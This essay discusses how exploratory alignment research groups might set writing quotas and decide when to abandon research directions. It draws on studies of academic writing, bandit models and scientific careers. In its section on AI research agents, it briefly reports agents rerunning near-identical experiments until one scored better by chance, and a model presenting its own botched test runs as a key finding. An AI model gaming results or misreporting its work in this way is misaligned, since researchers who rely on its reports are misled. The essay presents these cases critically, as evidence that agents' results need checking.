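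Boice concluded that outside pressure seems to help creativity, according to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Are you more creative when you're forced to work?* (2012). One group of academics had to pay a penalty if they wrote less than the three pages they had promised. They wrote just over three, apparently to avoid paying. Krashen prefers regular writing without a penalty, because the penalty nearly halved the number of ideas per page.

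Ideas per page may be the wrong measure for exploratory research. When the same nine people went from writing 0.4 pages a day to 3.2, they went from 0.32 ideas a day to 1.39, or about 0.38 ideas for each extra page. That is about half the earlier rate, but a group without a good question may be willing to write three dull pages to get one more idea.

The experiment is weak evidence. Sword (2016), in *Write every day!*, went back to Boice's original articles after years of recommending his methods. She found that 15 of the 42 participants had dropped out, ten of them from the group that wasn't supposed to write. All but one of the dropouts gave the nuisance of keeping records as their main reason. The pages may have been longhand drafts, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

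Sword also describes the middle group as writing only when in the mood, so the table's row for daily writing is less certain than it looks. Participants judged for themselves what counted as a new idea, and nobody else rated the ideas. Because the quota came with a fine, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Boice (1989), in *Procrastination, busyness and bingeing*, tested short daily writing sessions on new faculty who procrastinated. One group carried on as before, saving their writing for long free stretches that seldom came. A second group wrote for about 30 minutes a day and logged the time. A third did the same, but Boice also visited them unannounced twice a week to check their charts and encourage them. After a year, the people he visited had more than twice as many pages as those who only kept a log, and more than nine times as many as those who changed nothing. But only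 ten people took part in the program of daily sessions, and Boice had picked them himself. Twice-weekly visits from an energetic colleague are also a much stronger intervention than a deadline.

Boice admitted that people he had coached often slipped back once he stopped seeing them, and he came to recommend the least pressure that works. Sword's survey suggests that many people need no pressure. She asked 1,323 academics and other university writers in 15 countries about their habits. Only 12.8% of the 100 she interviewed as successful writers said they wrote, or tried to write, every weekday, compared with 11.5% of the rest. So daily writing isn't necessary for success, though it may still help someone who is stuck, as Boice's volunteers were.

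### The equal-odds rule

The other common argument for quotas comes from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who studied the careers of artists and scientists. He found that, on average, people made their most important works in the same periods as they made the most forgettable ones. The share of works that were important varied randomly over a career. Simonton called this the equal-odds rule, which says that the number of important works rises in proportion to total output.

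The Sarnecka Lab's blog (2017) explains the rule by comparing ideas to mutations. Researchers produce many papers and grant proposals without knowing which will succeed, and editors and funders select some of them. The proportion that succeeds is roughly constant across scientists and over one scientist's career.

Suppose that 5% of a researcher's posts are useful to others. If she writes 20, she can expect one useful post and has a 64% chance of at least one. With 60 posts, she can expect three, and her chance of at least one rises to 95%. She doesn't need to know in advance which posts will succeed, which helps because people are bad at predicting this, as Girotra and colleagues found when groups ranked their own product ideas.

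The careers Simonton studied, however, consist of works that people chose to make. A prolific scientist may publish a lot because she has a lot of good ideas, and a deadline won't give other people those ideas. Suppose a researcher would write ten posts without a quota, again with a 5% success rate, for an expected 0.5 hits. If a quota makes her write 30 and the rate holds, the expected number rises to 1.5. If the additional 20 posts succeed only 1% of the time, it is 0.7. If rushing also lowers the success rate of the original ten to 3%, it is back to 0.5, and her readers have 20 more posts to read.

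Success rates may also differ between people. *Strict Equal Odds*, by Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, offers a statistical test for this. If everyone had the same 5% success rate, people with 40 posts each would average two hits, and about 95% of them would have four or fewer by chance. A much wider spread would mean that some people are better at this than others. In *A cognitive interpretation is not at odds with equal odds*, Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke argue that a chance model of creativity is compatible with differences in ability. A group leader who sets everyone the same quota may therefore get most of the benefit from one or two members.

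Laboratory tests of the rule use tasks that are quicker than writing an alignment post. In *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, Jung and colleagues (2015) asked people for many uses of a common object and had judges rate the creativity of the answers. An author who rushes an alignment post loses time she needed to check whether it was true.

### Two writing days

MIRI tried a one-day quota at its Summer Fellows Program. On July 10, 2018, everyone attending had the whole day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss alignment. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 posts that resulted. MIRI held another writing day on August 22, 2019, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts besides Pace's own announcement.

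The main purpose was to practice publishing. In the comments on *Announcement*, Pace said that most participants weren't used to publishing online and that a delay would make it harder, like waiting a week to send an email you are nervous about. Participants could rely less on getting early criticism. LessWrong, the larger forum that also carried the posts, normally got five or six posts a day. One reader reported jumping between posts instead of thinking about one, and worried that getting so little response would discourage the newcomers. Pace promised roundups in the following weeks to give three to five posts at a time a second chance.

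Daniel Kokotajlo's post on commitment races has probably lasted best. It describes two negotiating agents who each gain by committing to a demand before the other does. Both therefore want to commit early, before they have thought carefully, and they may lock themselves into incompatible demands. Researchers who study bargaining between AI systems still call this a commitment race. By late 2025 the post had 165 points from readers' votes, the most of any post from either day, and 56 comments.

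Evan Hubinger's post concerned corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He wanted an account of what corrigibility would look like inside a model, so that people could check for it there instead of relying on the model's behavior. The post had 47 points, ranking twelfth out of 32, and 26 comments. Its later influence is harder to trace because Hubinger was adding to an existing debate, whereas Kokotajlo gave a problem a name that others could adopt.

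The votes were very uneven. Kokotajlo's other post argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improves gradually, and his two posts together received 23% of all the points from the 2019 day. The median post had 23 points. Some of the other popular posts came from MIRI's own researchers, who would probably have published anyway. For example, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote the two highest-scoring posts of 2018.

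Experienced readers could pick out some of the better-received posts early. About a month after the 2019 day, MIRI highlighted five posts from Pace's list, including Hubinger's and both of Kokotajlo's. All five were still above the median six years later, though the recommendation itself must have brought them some readers.

Nobody knows how many of the 60 posts had no influence on later work. Only four have no comments, but one of those is a comparative list of decision theories and problems, which people can use without commenting. To find out, someone would have to trace later links and citations to every post.

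The best-known work by people who posted on the 2018 writing day is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Hubinger, Garrabrant, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse published with Chris van Merwijk in 2019. It gave the field the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that pursues a goal of its own. Skalse's post from the writing day has 11 points and Mikulik's has 20. If the day helped them, it did so by bringing them together or getting them used to publishing, neither of which a count of posts would measure.

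### Inkhaven

In November 2025, Pace and others ran Inkhaven, a month-long residency for bloggers at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The 41 residents, some of whom wrote about alignment, each had to publish at least 500 words every day. When Scott Alexander announced the program on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he told applicants that anyone who missed a day would have to leave. Attendance cost $2,000 to $4,700, depending on housing and meals. Nobody dropped out, so the residents published at least 1,230 posts in total.

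In a survey at the end, 36 residents rated the program highly but gave the format of 30 posts in 30 days an average of only 6.4 out of 10, with a median of 7, which was about what they had expected. Many were glad they had finished old drafts and proved they could write every day. They reported less improvement in generating ideas than in most other skills. One resident explained that people already had plenty of ideas and had come to write them up. An exploratory group is often short of ideas, so Boice's result, though uncertain, would be more encouraging for it.

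The most common complaint about the format was that it discouraged longer work. One person admitted to publishing a lot of filler, and another held back most posts on touchy subjects because there was no time to be careful. *Inkhaven* (2025), written by a resident, praises the daily requirement but describes feeling pushed to slice long pieces into short ones. The resident strongly supported Pace's suggestion of a "Weekhaven", which would require one 3,500-word post a week, the same number of words as seven daily posts.

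A commenter proposed awarding points by length instead, such as one for 500 words, two for 1,200 and three for 2,000. This would reduce the temptation to split posts but not remove it, because an author could still earn four points by cutting a 2,000-word post into four 500-word pieces.

In *Inkhaven Retrospective*, Abram Demski, who also mentored residents, describes getting around the problem by writing quick "sacrifice posts" to free time for a few ambitious ones, such as *Condensation*. Someone who worked eight hours a day for 30 days and spent two hours on each of 25 weak posts would have 190 hours left for five strong ones, or 38 hours apiece. The equal-odds rule would then apply to roughly five serious attempts, not all 30 posts.

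Demski thought most of his posts were worse than his usual writing and that many deserved more time. He was also too busy to read most of the comments, which is a serious drawback for exploratory work because the criticism was supposed to be one of the main benefits. Still, he turned a backlog of drafts and outlines into 29 posts, and he expected that publishing once a week, which he had struggled to do before, would be easy afterward.

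The second cohort, in April 2026, kept to the deadline almost as well. Slime Mold Time Mold's *links for april 2026* (2026) reports that only one of about 55 residents missed a day. It is much less clear how good the posts were. In *inkhaven the 548th metapost*, one resident considers their post from the first day the best of the month, and readers gave it the most votes. One person's experience doesn't prove much, but it is what you'd expect if people arrive with one good idea and then have to find 29 more.

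Readers had trouble keeping up too. In *Inkhaven Bucket List*, Nottingham describes building a tool to filter the posts by topic and writer because the full stream was too much for her. Outside researchers are unlikely to keep up if even the residents can't.

### Daily, weekly and per-project quotas

A daily quota best suits people who find it hard to start a draft or to publish it. It leaves no time to run an experiment or wait for an expert's answer. In *I finished Inkhaven*, Lermen recalls having trouble coming up with an idea, starting late and finishing just before the deadline. A writer who starts that late has to use whatever idea comes to mind that evening.

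A weekly deadline gives the author time to try a small calculation and show a draft to a colleague, and still publish before losing interest. It can also fall just before the group's regular meeting, so that people have something to argue about. At least one April resident expected a weekly version to be worse practice than a daily one, and preferred to keep the daily pace with one day off a week. That is plausible if the aim is to become a better writer, but a research group cares more about whether anyone has checked the claims in a post.

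Some programs only set aside occasional days for writing, as MIRI did and as Refine did with its blog post days. This takes little time and helps newcomers publish for the first time, but it doesn't require anyone to return to the idea the next day.

A group can also require a write-up at the end of each project, including abandoned ones. This quota is the most likely to leave a usable record of a dead end, because by then the author knows what she tried and why it failed. Each project needs a time limit, though, or the author can put off the write-up indefinitely. A group could give each direction six weeks, require one page of notes every Friday, and publish a single post at the end whatever the result. The weekly notes help the group notice confusion early, and outsiders can use the final post.

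### What a quota shows when text is cheap

Publishing 30 posts in 30 days used to show at least that a person could sit down and write every day. An AI model can now produce 30 competent posts in an afternoon. Writing posts helps an author clarify her thinking only if she works out what she means herself, and a funder can't easily tell from the finished posts whether she did.

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for its June 2027 meeting. The committee explains that AI tools make it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. It feared too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

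The limit did not keep the total down. STOC's two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665. A cap on papers per author does not limit the number of authors. At least one person on the list has exactly five papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, sets a much looser limit of 25 in its *2027 Author Guidelines*.

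STOC's other rules may matter more to a small group. Under the call for papers, submissions are public and include the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, is adopting the same policy for 2027 after banning AI-generated text the year before, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). STOC also requires authors to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes on their main ideas and the difficulties they overcame. According to the STOC video instructions, they may use AI to make the slides, but an author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk.

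A research group can do this with less effort and a better test, because its members can interrupt. The author of the week's text explains the claim without notes, and someone else asks what would show it to be false. If she can't answer, the group has found a problem with the claim or her understanding of it that a word count wouldn't reveal, whoever or whatever wrote the text.

The equal-odds rule is an argument against a strict limit on publishing. If an author has 20 papers, one of which is important, and submits five at random, she has only a one in four chance of including it. The limit works well only if she can recognize her best work, and Girotra's groups mostly couldn't. But the rule doesn't account for readers' time, which is now scarcer than text. If six people each publish every week, the rest of the field has 312 posts a year to read. The six could keep writing weekly, have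 two outsiders choose one post a month to publicize, and leave the others in a public folder, where anyone about to try an idea can still check whether it has already failed.

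## A worked model of when to abandon a direction

A six-week limit is sensible for a research direction if a group can usually tell within a month whether it is working. If the first sign normally takes a year, the same limit makes the group drop nearly everything it tries, good or bad. A small model shows how the right limit depends on how quickly feedback arrives and how much effort it takes to start again.

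In the model, a direction is promising with probability *p*. In any month of work, a promising direction gives a first encouraging sign with probability *q*, and an unpromising one never does. The sign might be an experiment that comes out as predicted, or a definition that holds up against the first few attempted counterexamples. Entering a direction takes *c* months of reading, installing software and learning enough to ask a decent question. Much of Aether's one-day hackathon went to this kind of preparation. If *n* months of work pass without a sign, the group abandons the direction and enters a new one. The model assumes an unlimited supply of directions. It stops at the first sign, because the group is then exploiting a direction rather than looking for one.

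### Deriving the rate

A promising direction produces no sign in *k* months with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. A randomly chosen direction therefore produces a sign within *k* months with probability *p*(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ). Setting *k* = *n* gives the expected number of signs per direction.

The expected time takes one more step. The group always works the first month. It works the second only if the first was silent, the third only if the first two were silent, and so on. Month *k* + 1 therefore happens with probability 1 − *p*(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ), and adding up these probabilities gives the expected months of work. Over many directions, the number of signs per month approaches the expected signs per direction divided by the expected months per direction:

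rate = *p*(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) ÷ ( *c* + the sum, for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, of [1 − *p*(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ)] )

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, a group that gives up after two months without a sign gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 signs per direction. Each direction takes 2 months to enter, then one month of work and a second with probability 0.95, which makes 3.95 months on average. The rate is 0.019 signs a month, or one sign in about 53 months. The wait is long because only one direction in ten is good, so the group has to go through about 13 of them per sign.

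With the same *p* and *q*, the best limit rises with the time it takes to enter a new direction. If entry takes no time, the group should leave after one silent month, and it gets a sign every 20 months. If entry takes two months, the group should wait two silent months before leaving. If entry takes six months, it should wait three, and it gets a sign about every 101 months.

Now let signs be ten times rarer, so that *q* = 0.05. The table gives the average number of months per sign when *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 2.

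| Gives up after | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 600 |
| 2 months | **53** | 410 |
| 3 months | 56 | 350 |
| 6 months | 77 | 299 |
| 9 months | 103 | **293** |
| 12 months | 130 | 298 |

The best limit is now nine months, and even with that limit the group gets one sign about every 293 months, or more than 24 years. The year that Thomas Kwa's team spent at MIRI would be long enough for one direction.

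### Patience helps, but faster feedback helps more

Slow feedback justifies more patience because each silent month is only weak evidence against a direction. When *q* is 0.5, two silent months cut the probability that a direction is promising from 10% to 2.7%. When *q* is 0.05, they cut it only to 9.1%, and after nine silent months it is still 6.5%. The group leaves at that point because a new direction is a slightly better bet, although it hasn't learned that the old one is bad.

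The exact limit hardly matters, though. In the slow case, any limit from six to twelve months comes within about 2% of the best, so a group gains little by debating whether to stop in month eight or month ten.

Doubling *q* from 0.05 to 0.1 shortens the wait from 293 months to 175 if the group keeps its nine-month limit, and to 168 if it cuts the limit to six. A group with fast feedback still gets a sign every 103 months when its limit is nine months instead of the optimal two. No stopping rule brings a group with slow feedback close to that. Looking for a test that could fail next week, such as a toy model small enough to check by hand, is therefore a better use of time than adjusting the limit. Garrett and colleagues made this kind of change when they agreed to start with much smaller models.

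Choosing better directions also shortens the wait. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and feedback stays slow, the wait falls to 144 months, slightly shorter than if *q* doubled. But a group has very little idea whether it has become better at choosing directions, though it can usually tell whether a test takes a week or a year.

### Bandits, and why exploration loses out

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine's nickname, "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull used to learn about another machine is one not used on the machine that looks best. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins found a simple solution. A machine's Gittins index is the highest average return per unit of time that the gambler could get by playing it for a while and stopping at the best moment, with later returns counted for less. The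 gambler always plays the machine with the highest index. Each index depends on one machine alone, so the gambler doesn't have to plan for all the machines at once.

The stopping model gives the same answer without the discount on later returns. With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 2, a group that has just entered a direction has a 5% chance of seeing a sign in the next month. That chance falls to 2.6% after one month without a sign and 1.4% after two. A fresh direction averages 1.9% per month, counting the two months needed to enter it. The group should therefore stay after one month without a sign and leave after two.

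The index also explains why an uncertain option can be worth trying when it looks no better on average. For example, one project might reliably give a useful result every ten months, while another has a one in ten chance of giving one every month and a nine in ten chance of never giving any. Both average one result every ten months. The group should try the uncertain project first, because it can switch to the reliable one if no results come.

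Gittins's proof requires conditions that research seldom meets. Machines must not change while nobody plays them, and playing one must reveal nothing about another. Switching must also carry no penalty, and economists later showed that when it does, no index of this kind is always optimal. The stopping model still works with an entry cost only because all its new directions look alike and the group never has a reason to return to an old one.

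*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains why organizations tend to explore too little even though they face this problem all the time. Returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, come later, and often go to someone else. An organization that learns from experience therefore improves faster at exploitation, which raises the returns from exploitation and gives the organization another reason to continue. In the model's terms, people learn to prefer whatever has a high *q*. An organization can become so good at an inferior activity that it never gives a better one a fair trial.

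A small alignment group can feel this pull when it knows how to run one kind of experiment. The next experiment of that kind will almost certainly produce a graph, while a month spent working out what "goal" means may produce nothing. Targets can make this worse. March notes that many theories of organizations assume people search less when their best known option already meets the target. If the target is two papers a year and the familiar experiments supply them, the target gives the group no reason to look elsewhere.

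March also warned against only exploring, which leaves organizations with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence".

### Where the model breaks

Nobody knows *p* or *q*, and a group's own history can mislead it about *q*. Suppose half of all promising directions give signs quickly (*q* = 0.5) and half slowly (*q* = 0.05). After two months without a sign, 78% of the promising directions that remain are slow ones. A group that always quits at this point will never see a sign that would have come in month five, so in its records, good directions will appear to give signs early. To check, the group could occasionally continue a direction well past its usual limit, or ask other groups how long their first real signs took.

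Signs can also be false. Suppose an unpromising direction shows a sign in 5% of months. Even with *q* = 0.5, a sign in the first month then means only a 53% chance that the direction is promising, because unpromising directions are nine times as common. With *q* = 0.05, a sign is no evidence either way, since both kinds of direction produce signs equally often. Praise is particularly easy to mistake for a sign, as Garrett and colleagues did with Wentworth's praise.

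The model treats every change of direction as equally difficult, but a change is easier when people can reuse their skills. Moving from one interpretability method to another may take two weeks, whereas moving to decision theory might take a year. Studies of scientific careers find a "pivot penalty", a loss of impact that grows with the distance of the move. However, if a direction failed because one of its assumptions was false, a nearby direction may share that assumption, and then its *p* is lower than the group thinks.

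Finally, the model counts every sign as equally valuable. At the best limits, fast directions give about five and a half signs for each one from a slow direction. A group can still reasonably choose the slow direction if it expects the result to matter ten times as much. This is the usual defense of theoretical work, and the model doesn't rule it out, but the defense only works if a sign from the slow direction is worth more than about five and a half from fast ones.

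A group can still use the model before starting a new direction by having each member write down a guess for *p*, *q* and *c*. If one member expects a sign within two months and another within two years, they will disagree about when to stop, and it's better to find that out in the first week.

### Many groups dividing the work

A single group wants the best direction for itself, but a field should usually have people working on several at once. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the difference with eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's new chemistry. In this imagined case, the evidence favors phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until an experiment reverses the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist behaves rationally, but the community always puts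 all its effort into one theory even though the two are almost equally likely.

A made-up example shows how large the loss can be. Nine groups can each work on approach A or approach B. The right approach is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.1. Each group working on the right approach has a 50% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

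| How the groups divide | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|
| All nine on A | 60% |
| Six on A, three on B | 85% |
| Five on A, four on B | 86% |

If A is right, the other eight groups working on it will very probably succeed, so the ninth adds almost nothing. It would be the first group to work on B.

Kitcher argues that vanity can produce a good division of groups between approaches. Suppose the groups care only about credit, and all the groups on the successful approach have an equal chance of getting it. With everyone on A, each group has a chance of about 7%. The first group to move to B has a 15% chance, so it moves, and others follow until six are on A and three are on B, when no group gains by moving. This split gives an 85% chance of success without a coordinator, compared with 60% if every group backs the likelier approach.

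This works only if people can tell who succeeded. In a field without agreed standards, a group may earn more credit by doing well at what its peers already admire, which draws everyone toward A again. The groups also need to know how many others are working on each approach and how likely each is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticized Kitcher's model for assuming this knowledge. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes an alternative that treats approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring it. This suits exploratory research better, since researchers don't start out knowing that A and B are the options.

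Institutions can also move researchers to a neglected approach when credit doesn't. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on something like an invisible hand. A funder who sees nine applications for approach A can offer money for B, even if she doesn't think B is more likely to work.

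### Stubbornness

Groups can also lose a good division of effort by sharing results too widely. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between two options, one slightly better than the other. In each round, the scientists test whichever option they believe is better, then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they can see. If everyone sees every result, a run of unlucky results can persuade the whole community to drop the better option, and then nobody tests it again to discover the mistake. When scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some miss the unlucky ones and keep testing the better option long enough to correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections were more reliable in some settings, but they took longer to reach the right answer.

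Stubborn people can preserve a group's variety, as missing connections can. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that a community can keep its variety long enough either by limiting the information people share or by giving them extreme initial beliefs. Doing both was worse than doing either alone, because people then held on to their first opinions too long.

March had found something similar inside a single organization. His simulation has 50 members with beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, plus an official "code" of accepted beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code, while the code gradually shifts toward the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, but some of the shared beliefs may be false. Those beliefs are most accurate when the code changes quickly and members adopt it slowly. If members conform at once,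 nobody is left with better beliefs that could correct the code. A small group could imitate fast updating and slow conformity by adding a newcomer's objections to its shared agenda the same week, without pressing the newcomer to accept the rest of it. But the simulated members only recombine their initial beliefs and never run experiments, so in practice new evidence might matter much more than the speed of conformity.

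Zollman's result is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) varied the settings and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, little data in each round and nearly equal options. In other settings, better-connected communities did as well or better. Exploratory alignment research looks like one of the hard cases, since it has few people and little evidence. But nobody can measure how close its options are, and the simulations are too simple to determine how much a real community should communicate. The broader finding that communities do better if they keep several options open for a while holds across many more of these models.

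The stopping model suggests another limit on the value of stubbornness. With *q* = 0.5 and a two-month limit, one group misses a promising direction 25% of the time, while three groups that try it independently all miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if three groups try the same direction, they can expect only about 0.1 signs in total, compared with 0.225 if each tries a different one. Repeating another group's failed attempt is a poor use of time when there are plenty of other directions to try. It makes more sense when the options are few, as in Zollman's simulations, or when the direction would be unusually valuable if it worked.

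A group that publishes a dead end should say how long it tried and how soon it expected a sign, so that others can judge whether to try again. Nine months without a sign is only weak evidence against a direction when *q* is 0.05, because a group that waits that long still misses 63% of the promising directions it enters. If writing up each direction takes another half month, the fast group's wait for a sign rises from 53 months to 59. The field makes up that time if one report in eight saves another group the four months it would have spent on the same direction.

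### What AI research agents change

AI agents can already do much of the work of trying an idea, which should lower the entry time *c* in the model. But a lower *c* doesn't help much by itself when feedback is slow. With *q* = 0.05, cutting entry time from two months to half a month reduces the wait from 293 months to 241, and cutting it to zero reduces the wait to 200. Raising *q* to 0.5 would reduce it to 53. If agents make both entry and testing ten times faster, the wait also falls tenfold, but only if the months without feedback were spent on work that agents can do. Agents can't shorten the time it takes for someone else to try using a new definition.

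The clearest evidence of a very high *q* comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one known failure at a time, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

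The agents found methods that improved scores for all ten failures. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of these failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents reported the best of roughly 150 attempts. If each of 150 useless methods had a 1% chance of looking good, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. The reason to believe the improvement is real is that, for all ten failures, it also appeared on tests the agents had never seen.

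People had already supplied the most important part, a benchmark that showed within minutes whether an idea worked. An exploratory group is usually still looking for one. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, and that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test much longer. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had looked at using models for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems smarter than the people in charge. In that work, people can't look up whether an answer is right, and much of the goal is to create good feedback.

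Agents are worse at deciding what to give up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and the better of their results achieved only 15% of the published method's gains after adjusting for training time. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, began to implement the right method but dropped it after several negative experiments. It gave up too soon, which is the mistake the stopping model predicts for anyone who overestimates *q*.

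They also produce false signs. The first two models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and one of the models called the reruns fishing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A group that runs a hundred such experiments a week has to check the encouraging results by hand, and the time this takes belongs in *c*.

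By November 2026, newer models still had related weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models given research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If a hundred agents start with the same familiar idea, a field gets many more attempts but few new directions, as when nine groups work on approach A.

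Chen and colleagues saw this clustering too. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published approach, and on power seeking 95% belonged to one family. But teams that explored a wider range of methods did not score higher, and giving five agents five different human ideas to start from didn't help. Sharing results seemed to help the agents rather than mislead them. On sycophancy, they achieved 23% of the possible improvement when they could read each other's findings and 17% when they couldn't, though each condition was run only once.

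That is what one would expect where a mistake wastes only half an hour. An agent that follows the others in the wrong direction gets a poor score and can soon change course, as some did when a different training method began to work better. But a group that adopts the prevailing definition of "goal" may not learn for years whether that definition works. Requiring new ideas had mixed effects even with fast feedback. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the winning method did much better on open-ended tests of power seeking but worse on those of sycophancy. Nobody has run the same comparison on a problem where the agents first have to work out what to measure.

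## What career records show about changing topics

Nobody has followed enough alignment groups to measure how much changing direction sets them back. For older fields, databases record the publications and citations of millions of scientists. In these records, papers do worse the further they are from their author's earlier work, yet scientists tend to begin their best periods just after trying out many topics. These findings seem to support opposite advice, though Dashun Wang of Northwestern University co-wrote both studies.

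### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured how far each paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author cited before. A paper's pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity (a standard measure of how much two lists of proportions overlap) between the two mixes of journals. It is 0 if the mixes are the same and 1 if they share no journals.

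Suppose 60% of a researcher's past references were to a neuroscience journal and 40% to a psychology journal. If half of her next paper's references are to the neuroscience journal and half to an economics journal, the paper's pivot size is 0.41. If she cites only the economics journal, the pivot size is 1.

Hill and colleagues called a paper highly cited if it was in the top 5% for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were highly cited, but only 2.2% of those with the largest.

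Some of this gap reflects who pivots, since researchers whose work attracts little attention may change topics more often. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Papers with larger pivots also did worse than others in the same journal, so the gap isn't only due to people who pivot publishing in journals with fewer readers.

Comparing a researcher with herself can still mislead, because she may have changed topics just when she was running out of ideas. So Hill and colleagues also looked at changes prompted by outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew in scientists from many fields. Again, the further people had moved from their earlier topics, the worse their papers did.

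The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, published an evaluation of an earlier version. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the single evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the finding but suggested other explanations. One is that readers may take longer to notice a paper by someone new to their subject, in which case an early count exaggerates the penalty. Another is that journals' preferences change, so the penalty may partly reflect what editors currently want.

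The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. A biologist who switches from cells to ecosystems may keep citing the same general science journals and appear not to have changed topics.

For exploratory research, the most serious objection is that the study measures too little of the benefit of pivoting. A paper's citations don't measure what its author learned from writing it, which she may need for a much better paper three years later.

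### Exploring first, then focusing

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at longer stretches of work in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*. A hot streak is a run of unusually successful works close together. For scientists, they measured success by citations over ten years. They assumed that the success of each scientist's papers follows one of two bell curves, an ordinary one and a higher one, and estimated when the scientist switched to the higher one.

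To find a scientist's topics, they linked any two of that person's papers that had a reference in common and treated each cluster as a topic. They then measured how widely the papers were spread across topics, using entropy:

*H* = −(the sum of *p* log *p* over all topics) ÷ log *n*

Here *p* is the share of papers on a topic and *n* is the number of papers. *H* is 0 when every paper is on one topic and 1 when each has a topic of its own. For ten papers, it works out like this:

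| Papers on each topic | *H* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.27 |
| 5, 5 | 0.30 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| Ten topics, one paper each | 1 |

The chemist John Fenn worked on many topics before his hot streak, and his *H* was 0.55. During the streak he concentrated on electrospray ionization, a way of turning large molecules into charged particles so that chemists can weigh them, and his *H* fell to 0.25. He won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2002.

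Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among 20,040 scientists. They compared the real careers with 1,000 randomized versions in which each streak started at a random point. Before a real streak, scientists spread their work over more topics than expected by chance, and during it they concentrated on far fewer.

Next they divided careers into periods of exploration, when a scientist's *H* was above their own average, and periods of focus, when it was below. When focus followed exploration, a streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin. A streak was less likely than the baseline to begin when exploration didn't lead to focus, or when focus came without earlier exploration. Artists and film directors showed the same pattern.

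The 19.2% increase is relative, and the absolute change is small. According to the study's supplement, the baseline chance of a streak was 7.3%, so exploring and then focusing raised it to about 8.7%, or one extra streak for roughly every 71 times a scientist followed that sequence. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest.

They also tested some rival explanations. When a streak began, scientists were no more likely than expected by chance to start a new topic or receive a new grant, and they were less likely to change institutions. Their best-known co-authors were about as eminent as usual.

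It is harder to tell whether focusing on a topic causes a streak. A scientist who finds something promising will naturally keep working on it. In the stopping model, a group does the same, exploring until it sees a promising sign and then staying with that topic. A streak would then begin with a shift from exploration to focus even if focusing did nothing to improve the work.

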